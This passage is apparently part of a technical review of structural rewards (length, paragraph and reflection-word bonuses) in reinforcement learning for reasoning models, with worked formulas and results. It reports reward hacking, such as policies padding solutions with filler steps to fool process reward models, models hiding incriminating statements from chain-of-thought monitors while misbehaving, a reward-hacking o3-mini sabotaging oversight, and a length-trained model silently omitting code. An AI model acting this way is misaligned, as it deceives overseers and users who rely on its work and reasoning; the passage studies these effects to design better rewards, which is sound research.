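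Unlike an exact-match check, this can catch a paraphrase. But the policy could keep L at 1 by restating a different sentence each time, or by rewording gradually so that each version most resembles the previous one. Each restatement would still earn 0.8.

Nie and colleagues tested the penalty by removing it from their full method. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy, scored with partial credit for overlapping words, fell from 62.3 to 61.1, and the share of answers supported by the supplied text fell from 79.8% to 77.9%. Both drops are modest but larger than the standard deviation between runs, which averaged about 0.7 points for accuracy and 1 point for support. Removing a separate penalty for literal repetition cut accuracy to 54.7, so literal repetition was the more serious problem in this setting.

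### Attacks on the scores themselves

Even a rule that gives no credit for extra steps relies on the PRM's scores. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B without training a policy. They took correct solutions, changed the final answer to a wrong one, and searched for edits that would nevertheless raise the overall score. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r̄, appending m steps with an average of ū changes the mean by

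**m (ū − r̄) / (k + m)**

A solution whose three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has a mean score of 0.7. Adding five restatements that each score 0.9 raises the mean to about 0.83 but leaves the minimum at 0.3. On GSM8K, the search found 44 successful edits when the overall score was the mean and only one when it was the minimum. The successful edits padded the solution with extra "verification" steps, and plain filler worked as well as confident language. On the harder MATH-500, the search found 41 successful edits with the mean and 19 with the minimum, but the largest gain was 0.23 with the mean and 0.02 with the minimum.

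After the PRM was fine-tuned on such edits, Shihab and Afrin could exploit between 3.7% and 7.4% of held-out GSM8K problems when step scores were averaged, down from 14.8%. The worst remaining attack raised the score by about 0.2, compared with 0.33 before. The fine-tuning used only one type of edit, so it's unclear from this test whether the PRM would resist a new kind of attack.

Tiwari and colleagues gave a policy more freedom to find a PRM's weaknesses. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct against a small Skywork PRM, using only the PRM's score for the last step as the reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. This time, the policy wrote elaborate but faulty solutions.

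Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the solutions without changing the mathematics, to test what the PRM was rewarding. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained policy. They therefore attribute 43% of the gain to style. The other 57% may not reflect better reasoning, since rewording can leave other superficial features in place.

AIME problems are also very hard for a model of this size, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a stronger model trained on easier problems learned something useful from its PRM before starting to game it.

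## Effects on what the reasoning says and on behaviour outside training

Rewards for structure change the text that people read to check a model's work. That text can gradually reflect less of how the policy reaches its answers, even while accuracy holds steady. Habits learned on mathematics problems can also appear in other tasks.

### Text that does no work

*Vestigial reasoning* is text that training has reinforced because it accompanied a high reward, although the model doesn't need it to reach its answer.

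The standard example is a model that learns to approve or deny loan applications under a hidden rule, such as approving Canadians and denying Americans. After training, researchers made the model answer immediately, without a chain of thought. Its answers were mostly the same, though slightly less accurate. The model therefore no longer needed its reasoning for most loan applications, even where the reasoning looked relevant.

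This experiment doesn't establish how the idle text arose. The usual explanation is an argument about what training reinforces, which can be illustrated with two other hidden rules from the loan experiments, one to approve applicants with a positive net income and one to approve those with a negative net income. Suppose GRPO samples 16 answers about an applicant with a positive income. Eight answers mention the income, and seven of them approve the loan, because an untrained model treats income as a reason to approve. The other eight discuss something else, and four of them approve.

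| Hidden rule | Correct answers that mention income | Correct answers that don't | Average advantage of answers that mention income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve if income is positive | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 | +0.40 |
| Approve if income is negative | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 | −0.40 |

Income determines the right decision under both rules, but training makes the policy mention it more often under the first and less often under the second. Meanwhile, the policy can learn to choose its answer directly from the income, without writing about it. Once all 16 answers are correct, the outcome reward no longer removes whatever text the policy has come to write. This account fits the experimental results, in which the trained model mentioned the deciding attribute more often than before under some rules and less often under others. The experiments did not track how individual passages survived, so that part of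 the account is less certain than the finding that the model could answer without them.

The loan task is also unusually easy to do without writing anything down. If a model needs several pages of algebra to solve a problem, that reasoning can't be purely vestigial. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model predicts text more accurately, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. Vestigial reasoning may therefore become possible on harder tasks as models improve.

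Once every answer in a group is correct, a structural term in the reward changes what happens to idle text. A length penalty favours the answers with the least idle text, so in the loan task the policy would probably end up writing no reasoning, much as Qwen3-8B did when it learned to forecast research results. A bonus for paragraphs or words of reflection would instead reinforce the idle text.

Researchers disagree about whether idle text in the reasoning should be removed. It uses tokens and may mislead a reader who takes it as an explanation. But it can preserve traces of how the policy once handled similar cases, which are unreliable evidence but more informative than no text. The case for removal seems stronger when a model can answer directly, since an empty chain of thought makes it obvious that the reader has no explanation.

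### Side effects of a length penalty on Qwen3-4B

The most detailed test of side effects used Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters. Researchers trained it on 2,400 mathematics problems, sampling eight answers to each, with the reward

**R = C · (1 − α · σ(z)), where z = (L − μ) / s**

C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the answer's length, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the group's correct answers. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 as z increases and equals 0.5 when z is 0. With α at 0.4, the value used most, a correct answer of average length receives a reward of 0.80. The reward is 0.89 for a correct answer one standard deviation shorter and 0.71 for one a standard deviation longer. A wrong answer receives 0 at any length, so the policy gains nothing from a short guess unless it is right.

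The researchers did not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, so α kept its influence in groups of correct answers. They shortened outputs to as little as about 15% of their original length and saw no collapse. Accuracy on AIME 2025 did not noticeably fall, but they sampled only one answer per problem at each checkpoint, which is too few to detect a small decline.

**The model took shortcuts more often after training.** One task was to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained a single error, "independant". Before training, the model checked the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After 100 steps with α at 0.4, it was right 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it had checked whole paragraphs at once and found no mistakes. With about 100 attempts per model, a difference this large is fairly unlikely to be chance. However,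 the comparison was with the untrained model, so some of the drop may come from reinforcement learning in general. The model went back to checking every word when the prompt told it to think step by step, so it had kept the ability but changed its default strategy.

The other task was to turn one method of a Python-style class into a standalone function and return the complete code. The researchers gave it to their most compressed model, which they had trained for a further 60 steps with α at 0.6. In two problems, the model wrote the new function correctly and copied the class as far as the old method, but then often stopped, leaving out the remaining methods, none of which needed changes. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later method did need editing, the model's performance recovered completely.

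The policy made every edit that mattered but left working code out of the new file, which has been called a nuanced form of laziness. The consequences could be serious, since anyone who replaced the old file with the new one would lose that code. A language model that read the chain of thought could not detect the omission, because the policy never wrote that it was going to skip anything.

**Refusals became shorter.** Researchers gave 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception to three small models trained with length penalties, including Qwen3-4B. All three gave more flat refusals and fewer refusals with an explanation. Their compliance rates changed only slightly, and in different directions. A flat refusal takes fewer tokens, so the preference for brevity seems to extend beyond mathematics to an unrelated task.

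**Ordinary conversation hardly changed.** A language model compared how versions of Qwen3-4B trained with and without the penalty answered 100 real user requests. It found similar rates of confident falsehoods, confusion, hostile tone, and too much or too little information. A sample of 100 would reveal a large change but could easily miss one that rarely appears.

The researchers concluded that the penalty had no critically bad side effects. That seems fair for the reasoning lengths they tested, although the missing methods show that a model can do well on mathematics while becoming less reliable at routine copying. The models were small, and the researchers expected behaviour to change at some point if the reasoning became much shorter.

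### Whether the reasoning admits its influences

The same researchers also tested whether shorter reasoning leaves out more of what influenced a model's answer. They gave the models about 5,000 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they counted its reasoning as faithful if another language model judged that the chain of thought treated the hint as a reason for switching.

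Faithfulness rose with the strength of the penalty in all three models. It also rose roughly in proportion to how much the penalty shortened the models' answers on MATH-500. This contradicts Arora and Zanette, who reported that their length penalty reduced faithfulness in models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

Much of the disagreement comes from the measure. Arora and Zanette searched the reasoning for words such as "professor". Their method counts a model as faithful if it writes that the professor prefers B, says it must think for itself, and then chooses B without giving the professor's view as a reason. The newer test counts the same passage as unfaithful. When its designers ran a keyword search on Arora and Zanette's models, they largely reproduced the earlier results, but only after trying several positions for the hint in the prompt. The newer measure is better because it judges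 whether the reasoning relies on the hint, which is closer to what a reader needs to know.

Before training, shorter answers were already more faithful in some length ranges, so the penalty might have raised faithfulness just by making the model write more of them. The researchers calculated how faithful Qwen3-4B would have been if only the distribution of lengths had changed, which left about 59% of the increase under the strongest penalty unexplained. They looked for the cause in the model's internal activity and in its use of "wait" but did not find it. Another possibility is that training changed which questions the model switched its answer on, since the faithfulness rate covers only those questions.

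In a follow-up test, the researchers asked each model whether the hint had influenced its choice. When the original reasoning had mentioned the hint, the penalised model was more likely to acknowledge the hint's influence, even if the untrained model had written that reasoning. Together, these results are good evidence that a moderate length penalty need not make reasoning less candid, but they do not show that brevity itself causes candour.

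### Whether a reader can monitor the model

Faithfulness to a hint is one part of *monitorability*, which is how well someone can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning and actions. In an example from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model that states in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves this out. OpenAI evaluates monitorability during training and again before deploying a model.

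Training on correct answers alone can improve monitorability, according to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026). Allowing a longer context during training sometimes reduced the gains, even when it improved performance. Training on extremely hard problems brought almost no gain compared with problems of medium difficulty, and monitorability scores were consistently lower on harder test problems. The context-length result is only indirect evidence about length proxies, because a longer limit differs from a reward for length, but it counts against the assumption that more reasoning is easier to check.

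The same work examined attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text when it writes the next token. Higher monitorability correlated with more attention to the prompt from both the reasoning and the answer, but often with less attention from the answer to the reasoning. These are only correlations, but they would be consistent with a model that works out its answer largely from the question and writes readable reasoning that the answer depends on less.

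Other tests measure *controllability*, a model's ability to change features of its chain of thought when told to. A low score is reassuring, because reasoning that a model can't easily reshape is better evidence of what it is doing. In one test, a model has to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported results for more than 13 models. Scores ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek-R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most were below 10%. The same models scored between 37.8% and 69.3% when the instructions applied to their final output. DeepSeek-R1's low score may help explain why it struggled to follow token budgets in its prompt.

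OpenAI, whose researchers took part in that work, found that controllability fell when models reasoned for longer and when they had more training after the initial stage. The Decoder reports that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers reduced it more than tenfold. In November 2026, however, Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can increase controllability. They expect monitoring models through their reasoning to become harder as the models become more intelligent, although they describe their measures as imperfect proxies for monitorability.

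The two findings can both be true, since the effect may depend on what the training rewards. Structural rewards matter here because some teach a policy to control the form of its reasoning. A penalty on "wait" trains it to avoid a word, which is close to what the "chromosome" test measures, and L1 trains it to write to a requested length. A length penalty might also raise controllability simply by shortening the reasoning. Running the same tests before and after training with each kind of reward would show whether these skills carry over.

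### Whether a reward should depend on the reasoning

Developers who rely on reading a model's reasoning have a reason not to reward its content. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out early guidelines for the safety evidence developers should have before continuing a large reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, to prevent models from learning to evade monitoring. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI expects to revise them.

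If a grader reads the chain of thought, training favours reasoning that the grader scores highly. Models trained to avoid incriminating statements in their reasoning have sometimes dropped the statements but continued the misbehaviour they revealed. The reasoning then becomes less useful as independent evidence of what the model is doing, even if the grader's scores improve.

A token count can't target a statement in this way, but it can still affect whether the policy makes it. Suppose two correct answers are identical except that one includes a 20-token sentence admitting that the policy relied on a hint. In a GRPO group of two with a brevity bonus, the answer with the admission gets an advantage of −1 and the other gets +1, so training makes the admission less likely. The same would happen to any other 20 tokens that the policy could omit without changing its answer, so over many groups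 the effect is spread across all such text. A judge that scores admissions lower would penalise that sentence specifically, even if both answers were the same length.

| Reward | What the program reads | Can it target particular content? |
|---|---|---|
| Token count | Length | No |
| Paragraph or tag count | Line breaks or markers | No |
| Penalty on reflection words | Words on a list | Only through those words |
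| Process reward model or language-model judge | The whole text | Yes |

OpenAI's reason therefore applies fully to process reward models, which must read the reasoning to score it. It applies much less to token counts. The results on Qwen3-4B support this distinction, since admissions became more common under the length penalty. But penalizing a count can still make reasoning harder to use. For example, a paragraph penalty can lead the policy to merge its paragraphs, and a strong length penalty can leave the thinking block empty.

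A penalty on words such as "wait" and "actually" falls in between, since a policy that avoids the words may also drop the corrections they introduce. In the version of Qwen3-4B trained without a length penalty, among answers of similar length, those that used "wait" more often were more likely to acknowledge the professor's hint. This correlation doesn't show that using the word causes the model to acknowledge the hint, but it gives developers a reason to check whether penalising the word also removes other behaviour.

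Some rewards for the form of reasoning help readers, such as DeepSeek-R1's bonus for writing in one language. Banning all rewards that depend on the reasoning would rule out this bonus as well as a judge that scores content, although only the judge can penalise a statement for what it reveals.

### Whether learned gaming spreads

A policy that learns to earn reward by padding its paragraphs might also become more likely to exploit other rewards or to behave badly elsewhere. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes recent evidence as suggesting that reward hacking generalises widely.

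*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports more mixed results. The researchers examined a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned to hack its rewards and a version of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking. They compared each with a version that had not learned to hack. All the models scored 0% on the main test of misaligned behaviour.

In other tests, the hacking version of o3-mini became more likely to sabotage oversight, while its comparison model became less likely to. In the hacking version of GPT-4o, an internal feature that the researchers associate with a toxic persona was more active on the questions from the main test, although the model's answers were not misaligned. The researchers consider this suggestive evidence that such features could give early warning of undesirable behaviour. In these experiments, reward hacking thus spread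 to some related behaviour but did not produce general misalignment.

Neither model learned to hack through a reward for length, paragraphs, tags or branches, so these results provide little evidence about structural proxies. Exploiting a flaw in a code test also differs from adding a line break, because a model may represent the exploit as cheating, whereas line breaks are a normal part of writing.

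The habit that structural training rewards has clearly spread to other tasks. Qwen3-4B learned brevity on mathematics and then gave curt refusals and incomplete code. Brevity was the intended result of that training, so its spread does not show that gaming one reward makes a policy more likely to game another. A direct test would train two copies of a model with the same paragraph bonus, but let one earn it by adding blank lines and the other only by adding distinct steps. If the first copy then tampered more often with the tests in a programming task, the gaming itself would be the likely cause.

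## Designing a reward in which the count alone does not pay

In most of the cases so far, the policy could earn reward for a count without having the quality that the count was meant to measure. Designers can prevent some of this by tying the count to correctness, limiting the reward it can earn, or rewarding what each step adds. These methods suit any structural proxy, but researchers have tested them mainly for controlling length, on models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters trained on mathematics.

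### Ranking correct answers above wrong ones

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and both also receive β · S, where the structural score S lies between 0 and 1. The lowest reward for a correct answer is 1, and the highest for a wrong answer is β. Every correct answer therefore outranks every wrong one only if

**β < 1**

On other scales, β times the range of S must be smaller than the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers. A raw paragraph count has a wide range, so a β that works for ordinary answers can fail for unusually long ones.

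This condition stops a well-formatted wrong answer from earning more reward than a correct one, but accuracy can still fall, as it did with the length reward in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, which satisfied the condition.

One reason is that a policy can trade accuracy for structure across many questions. If its accuracy is p and its average structural score is s̄, its average reward is

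**p + β · s̄**

With β at 0.5, a policy with 80% accuracy and an average score of 0.2 gets an average reward of 0.90, while one with 60% accuracy and an average score of 0.9 gets 1.05. A small β limits the loss of accuracy, because the policy with the highest average reward can be at most β less accurate than the most accurate policy. With β at 0.01, the largest possible loss is one percentage point. This guarantee does not hold under GRPO, because β cancels in groups where every answer is correct or every answer is wrong.

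Another reason is that a count is often easier to improve than accuracy. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a second reward for any answer of at most 4,000 tokens. Under GRPO, lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5 changed the share of AIME answers over the limit by at most 0.4 percentage points. That share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped.

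### Paying only for correct answers

*Gating* means paying the structural term only when the answer is correct. With C equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward becomes

**R = C + β · C · S**

A quick wrong guess now earns nothing. The average reward is p (1 + β · s̄), where s̄ is the average score among correct answers. Of the two policies above, the more accurate one would now earn more, 0.88 compared with 0.87. But if the less accurate policy raised its structural score to 1, it would earn 0.90. Gating increases the reward a policy loses when its accuracy falls, but a policy can still come out ahead by giving up some accuracy for a higher structural score.

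Gating also can't distinguish a sound solution from a lucky guess or an answer with no reasoning. In one run, Qwen3-1.7B lost a third of its accuracy when Lee and colleagues gave it a bonus only for short correct answers.

A designer can go further and leave out of training any group whose answers are all correct or all wrong. Skipping all-wrong groups matters only if wrong answers receive the structural term, as they did in Step Pruner. Skipping all-correct groups prevents structure alone from deciding which of their answers the update favours. However, the policy then gets no direct pressure towards brevity on questions it always solves, even though answers to easy questions are often longer than necessary. The structural term also still has more influence in nearly uniform groups, which remain in training, than in evenly split ones.

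### Caps, thresholds and falling weights

A cap pays for the first K units of a count n and nothing beyond them:

**S = min(n, K) / K**

A threshold pays only when the count reaches K:

**S = 1 if n ≥ K, and 0 otherwise**

Both stop the policy from earning ever more reward by padding, and they keep S between 0 and 1, so the designer can satisfy the ordering condition. The policy can still reach K in whatever way is easiest, such as writing "wait" 20 times. A threshold also gives no guidance below K, because a count of zero earns the same as a count of K − 1.

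Under GRPO, falling just short of a cap can carry a large penalty. Suppose all 16 answers in a group are correct, 15 reach the cap, and the other is one keyword short. The 15 each get an advantage of +0.26 and the other gets −3.87, whatever the values of β and K. The pressure to add keywords disappears only when every answer reaches the cap.

*Annealing* lowers β during training. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, which reduces the weight of the added reward until it reaches zero. After that, the policy can earn reward only from the original task. Kimi K2.5's developers also gradually reduced their bonuses for parallel work to zero.

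Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the structural term fades more abruptly than β during annealing. Suppose S has a standard deviation of 0.1 within an all-correct group, and the program adds 0.0001 to the denominator. The structural term then has 99% of its full strength when β is 0.1, 91% at 0.01, and 50% at 0.001. If β falls linearly from 0.1 to zero, the term keeps more than 90% of its strength for the first nine-tenths of the schedule.

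Habits learned under the bonus may also persist after it is removed, because the outcome reward alone doesn't eliminate idle sub-agents or empty paragraphs that don't affect the answer. Annealing works best when the bonus only has to get the policy to try something, such as delegating, that the outcome reward can then reinforce if it helps. It works poorly for enforcing brevity, because once the length penalty is gone, a correct answer earns the same outcome reward whatever its length.

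### Multiplying instead of adding

*Group Relative Reward Rescaling*, or GR³, is a method from *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* that multiplies the task reward by a factor that falls with length:

**R′ = R / (1 + α · L / L̄)**

R is the task reward, between 0 and 1, L is the answer's length, and L̄ is the group's average length. The researchers set α to 0.33 for mathematics. A correct answer of average length receives a reward of 0.75, while a wrong answer receives 0 at any length.

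The table compares this with the additive rule R − 0.33 · L / L̄ in a group with an average length of 4,000 tokens.

| Answer | Tokens | Additive reward | Additive advantage | Multiplied reward | Multiplied advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,000 | 0.84 | +1.23 | 0.86 | +1.23 |
| Correct | 6,000 | 0.51 | +0.62 | 0.67 | +0.74 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | −0.08 | −0.47 | 0 | −0.98 |
| Wrong | 7,000 | −0.58 | −1.38 | 0 | −0.98 |

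The additive rule discourages the quick wrong guess only about a third as strongly as the long failed attempt, whereas multiplying treats them alike. If a group contained only these two wrong answers, the additive rule would give the quick guess an advantage of +1, and multiplying would give both answers an advantage of 0.

When the task reward is either 0 or 1, multiplying is the same as gating. The two differ when answers can receive partial credit. Suppose a judge gives 0.9 to an essay of 1,500 tokens and 0.6 to one of 500. The additive rule gives the worse essay a higher reward, 0.44 to 0.41, while multiplying gives the better essay a higher reward, 0.60 to 0.52. Multiplying still trades some quality for brevity, since the short essay would get a reward of 0.64 if the judge had scored it 0.75, which is more than the long essay gets.

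With partial credit, a designer could instead apply the penalty only above a certain score. GR³ tested several such thresholds on chat tasks. All of them produced lower task rewards than GRPO without a penalty, and outputs shorter than the original model's.

Multiplying the reward by a length factor is unsafe if rewards can be negative. If a wrong answer earned −1 before scaling, one half the average length would get −0.86 and one 1.5 times the average length would get −0.67, so the policy would gain by padding wrong answers. GR³ avoids this in chat training by converting the judge's scores to values between 0 and 1.

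The results were strong. The table shows them for the 7-billion-parameter model in mathematics and for Qwen3-8B in chat. Arena-Hard, a chat test, uses a language model as the judge.

| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy | Tokens | Arena-Hard score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 13,213 | 77.2 | 1,171 |
| GRPO | 57.1% | 11,079 | 90.6 | 2,343 |
| GR³ | 60.1% | 7,923 | 92.8 | 1,178 |

The mathematics results can't show that multiplying is better than gating, because the two are equivalent there. Arora and Zanette's penalty is also gated, yet it did much worse in the GR³ paper's tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. After 800 steps, accuracy on MATH-500 was 76.0% with a penalty weight of 0.01 and 60.5% with a weight of 0.2, compared with 88.7% for GR³. On AIME 2024, both weights did about as well as plain GRPO, so the damage was mainly on easier questions. In one example, the policy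 was asked to rotate 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, wrote a single faulty line, and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i.

The researchers blame the way Arora and Zanette measure length, in standard deviations from the group's average. On an easy question, the answers may differ by only a few tokens, so a few extra tokens count as a large excess. GR³ divides by the average length, which is large enough to keep such differences small. But GRPO's normalisation would magnify them again in any group where every answer is correct. GR³ leaves those groups out, and this may explain more of its advantage than the formula does. Running GR³ with and without those groups would show whether it does.

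The researchers left out all-correct groups because of how they chose α. They wanted a top-scoring answer of average length to have an advantage of at least zero, and chose the largest α that met this condition at least 99.9% of the time early in training. In all-correct groups, the condition fails whenever lengths differ. For example, if two correct answers are 0.5 and 1.5 times the average length, their rewards are 0.86 and 0.67. The mean is 0.76, so an answer of average length, with a reward of 0.75, would have a negative advantage.

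GR³ also rewards further shortening at any length. Its factor depends on length relative to the group, so a policy that averages 200 tokens gains as much from a 10% cut as one that averages 10,000. Only the loss of correct answers limits the shortening.

### Normalising each reward separately

GRPO adds the rewards first and normalises the sum. Liu, Dong and colleagues reverse the order. Their method, GDPO, computes one advantage from correctness alone and another from structure alone, then adds them with weights:

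**A = w_C · A_C + w_S · A_S**

GDPO then rescales the results across the whole batch of questions. Suppose one of two answers earns neither reward. GRPO gives the two answers advantages of −1 and +1 whether the other answer earns one reward or both. With equal weights and before the final rescaling, GDPO gives −1 and +1 if it earns one, and −2 and +2 if it earns both.

More important for a structural proxy, the weight no longer cancels. In an all-correct group, A_C is zero and A_S is multiplied by w_S. If w_S is 0.01, a rise of one standard deviation in the structural score adds 0.01 to the advantage in every kind of group. Under GRPO, the same rise adds 1.00 in an all-correct group, however small β is.

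Two problems remain. GDPO treats lengths of 1,000 to 1,030 tokens like lengths of 1,000 to 4,000 in every group, whereas GRPO does so only in groups with uniform correctness. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation can also restore the structural term's influence. If every group in a batch were all-correct, only structure would vary, and the division would cancel w_S.

The table averages Liu, Dong and colleagues' results for the 7-billion-parameter model over five sets of mathematics problems, with equal weights for length and correctness.

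| Who earns the length reward | Algorithm | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | None | 68.0% | 54.2% |
| Any short answer | GRPO | 68.3% | 0.9% |
| Short correct answers | GRPO | 68.3% | 10.7% |
| Any short answer | GDPO | 68.9% | 0.2% |
| Short correct answers | GDPO | 70.3% | 4.9% |

Under GRPO, gating relaxed the length limit without raising average accuracy. Gating combined with GDPO's separate normalisation did best, though almost two-thirds of the gain from gating under GDPO came from AIME, which has only 30 problems. Lowering the weight of the length reward also had a more predictable effect with gating, since the share of long answers rose steadily as the weight fell.

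A simpler way to stop β from cancelling is to drop the division by the standard deviation. This helped ThreadWeaver, but not when Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools in a required format. Over five runs, the share of correctly formatted outputs averaged 76.3% with GRPO, 80.7% with GDPO and 0% without the division. Standard GRPO amplifies the format reward whenever answers are equally correct, and the model may have needed that amplification to learn the format. The same amplification helps a policy game a count, so whether to remove it depends on whether the designer wants the structure for its own sake.

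### Bonuses that cancel by the end

Klassen (2016), in slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a badly designed bonus that Randløv and Alstrøm gave an agent riding a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles near its starting point and collected the bonus on each lap. Similarly, a policy can restate a finished step to earn another paragraph bonus.

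Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that prevents this. The designer assigns each state a number called its *potential*, Φ. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the text so far. Moving from state s to state s′ earns

**F = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)**

where γ is the discount factor. Let Φ be the number of paragraphs so far, and let γ be 1. Starting a paragraph raises the potential by 1 and earns a bonus of 1. Over an answer with N transitions, the bonuses add up to

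**(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_N − Φ_N₋₁) = Φ_N − Φ₀**

Every potential in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Φ₀ is zero because the answer starts with no paragraphs. If the designer also sets the potential of a finished answer to zero, the total is zero. An answer with three paragraphs earns +1 three times and then −3 when it ends, and one with 30 paragraphs earns +1 thirty times and then −30.

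The final potential must be zero, because otherwise the total is the number of paragraphs, which is the original bonus. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. The better ending has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the worse one has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. If these potentials are not set to zero and γ is 1, the worse ending earns 1,000 and the better one 110. The paper's derivation also covers episodes that stop after a fixed number of steps. A training program must therefore apply the final deduction to answers it cuts off at the length limit, or the policy could keep its bonuses by never finishing.

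When the bonuses cancel, every policy's average reward changes by the same constant, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that if a bonus for moving between states doesn't have this form, it changes the best policy in some tasks. A plain bonus per paragraph is therefore not safe in general, though it may do no harm on a particular task.

This protection does not help a designer who wants shorter reasoning for its own sake, because potential-based bonuses cannot change which policy is best. Suppose a policy can solve a problem in 500 tokens or in 5,000. Both answers earn 1 for correctness, and the bonuses add zero to each, so the total reward is the same. To favor the shorter answer, the designer has to penalize each token and accept the risks of doing so.

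The cancellation also means these bonuses do nothing under ordinary GRPO, which uses only the total reward for each answer. They can help an algorithm that estimates the value of each state during training. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that they have the same effect as giving such an algorithm different starting estimates. A good potential is therefore a good estimate of future reward. For a mathematics problem, it should estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from the current text, and a paragraph count is a poor estimate of that chance.

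### Paying for what a step contributes

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure something close to that chance. Their method, SWAP, cuts the reasoning into segments of about 350 tokens. After each segment, it asks how probable the policy itself would find the correct answer if it had to answer at that point. Let ℓₖ be the logarithm of that probability after segment k, averaged over the answer's tokens, and ℓ₀ the value before any reasoning. The segment's gain is

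**Δₖ = max(0, ℓₖ − max(ℓ₀, …, ℓₖ₋₁))**

A segment earns credit only if it makes the correct answer more probable than it was at any earlier point. The gains in an answer add up to its highest ℓ minus ℓ₀, so the policy can't raise the total by splitting the same gain across more segments. A repeated segment earns nothing unless it raises the probability above its previous high.

SWAP also penalises a correct answer that is longer than the median correct answer in its group. If L is its length and M is the median, the total penalty is

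**P = λ · (L − M) / M**

The method divides the penalty P among the segments. Segment k's share is proportional to exp(−gₖ / τ), where gₖ = ℓₖ − ℓₖ₋₁ is the change in ℓ at segment k and τ sets how unequal the shares are. The segments that contribute least therefore receive the largest shares.

The table uses a correct answer with 1,400 tokens and four segments, and a median length of 1,000 tokens. It sets λ to 1, as Li and colleagues do, so P is 0.4. It also sets τ to 1 and ℓ₀ to −2.0.

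| Segment | ℓ afterwards | Change | Gain Δ | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, sets up the equation | −1.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 2, tries a wrong approach | −1.8 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| 3, returns to the equation | −1.4 | +0.4 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 4, solves it | −0.3 | +1.1 | 1.1 | 0.04 | 1.06 |

The gains total 1.7. If every rise counted, they would total 2.0, and the policy could earn more reward by casting doubt on its answer and then recovering. Jiang and colleagues' reflection reward can be exploited this way because it counts any segment that raises the probability.

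Finally, SWAP normalises the segment rewards across the group's correct answers and credits each token with the sum of the normalised rewards from its own segment onwards. For correct answers only, it adds this credit, with a weight of 0.3, to the usual advantage for correctness. The normalisation makes the credit depend on the number of segments again. If the average segment reward is positive, an empty segment lowers an answer's total, which encourages brevity. If the average is negative, a correct answer shorter than the median could gain by adding an empty segment.

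Li and colleagues left out parts of the method to see what each contributed. The table shows averages over five sets of mathematics problems for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 9,775 |
| Correctness with a length penalty on the whole answer | 48.6% | 4,251 |
| Segment rewards alone | 45.4% | 4,004 |
| Correctness and gains, no length penalty | 52.5% | 5,726 |
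| The same, with the penalty shared equally | 53.4% | 4,676 |
| Full method | 53.4% | 3,486 |

Sharing the penalty by contribution instead of equally reduced length by a quarter at the same accuracy. Most of the improvement in accuracy seems to come from the gains themselves. Without a reward for correctness, the model was less accurate after training than before, so rewarding contribution cannot replace checking the answer. For a 7-billion-parameter model, SWAP scored 66.8% with 4,072 tokens, only slightly better than Laser-D, a variant of the Laser length reward, which scored 66.7% with 4,573 tokens.

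The results also depended on segment size. With segments of about 150 tokens, accuracy on MATH-500 was 83.6%, compared with 86.5% at the usual 350 tokens. With 650-token segments, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 33.9% to 29.0%, and answers there became more than 50% longer.

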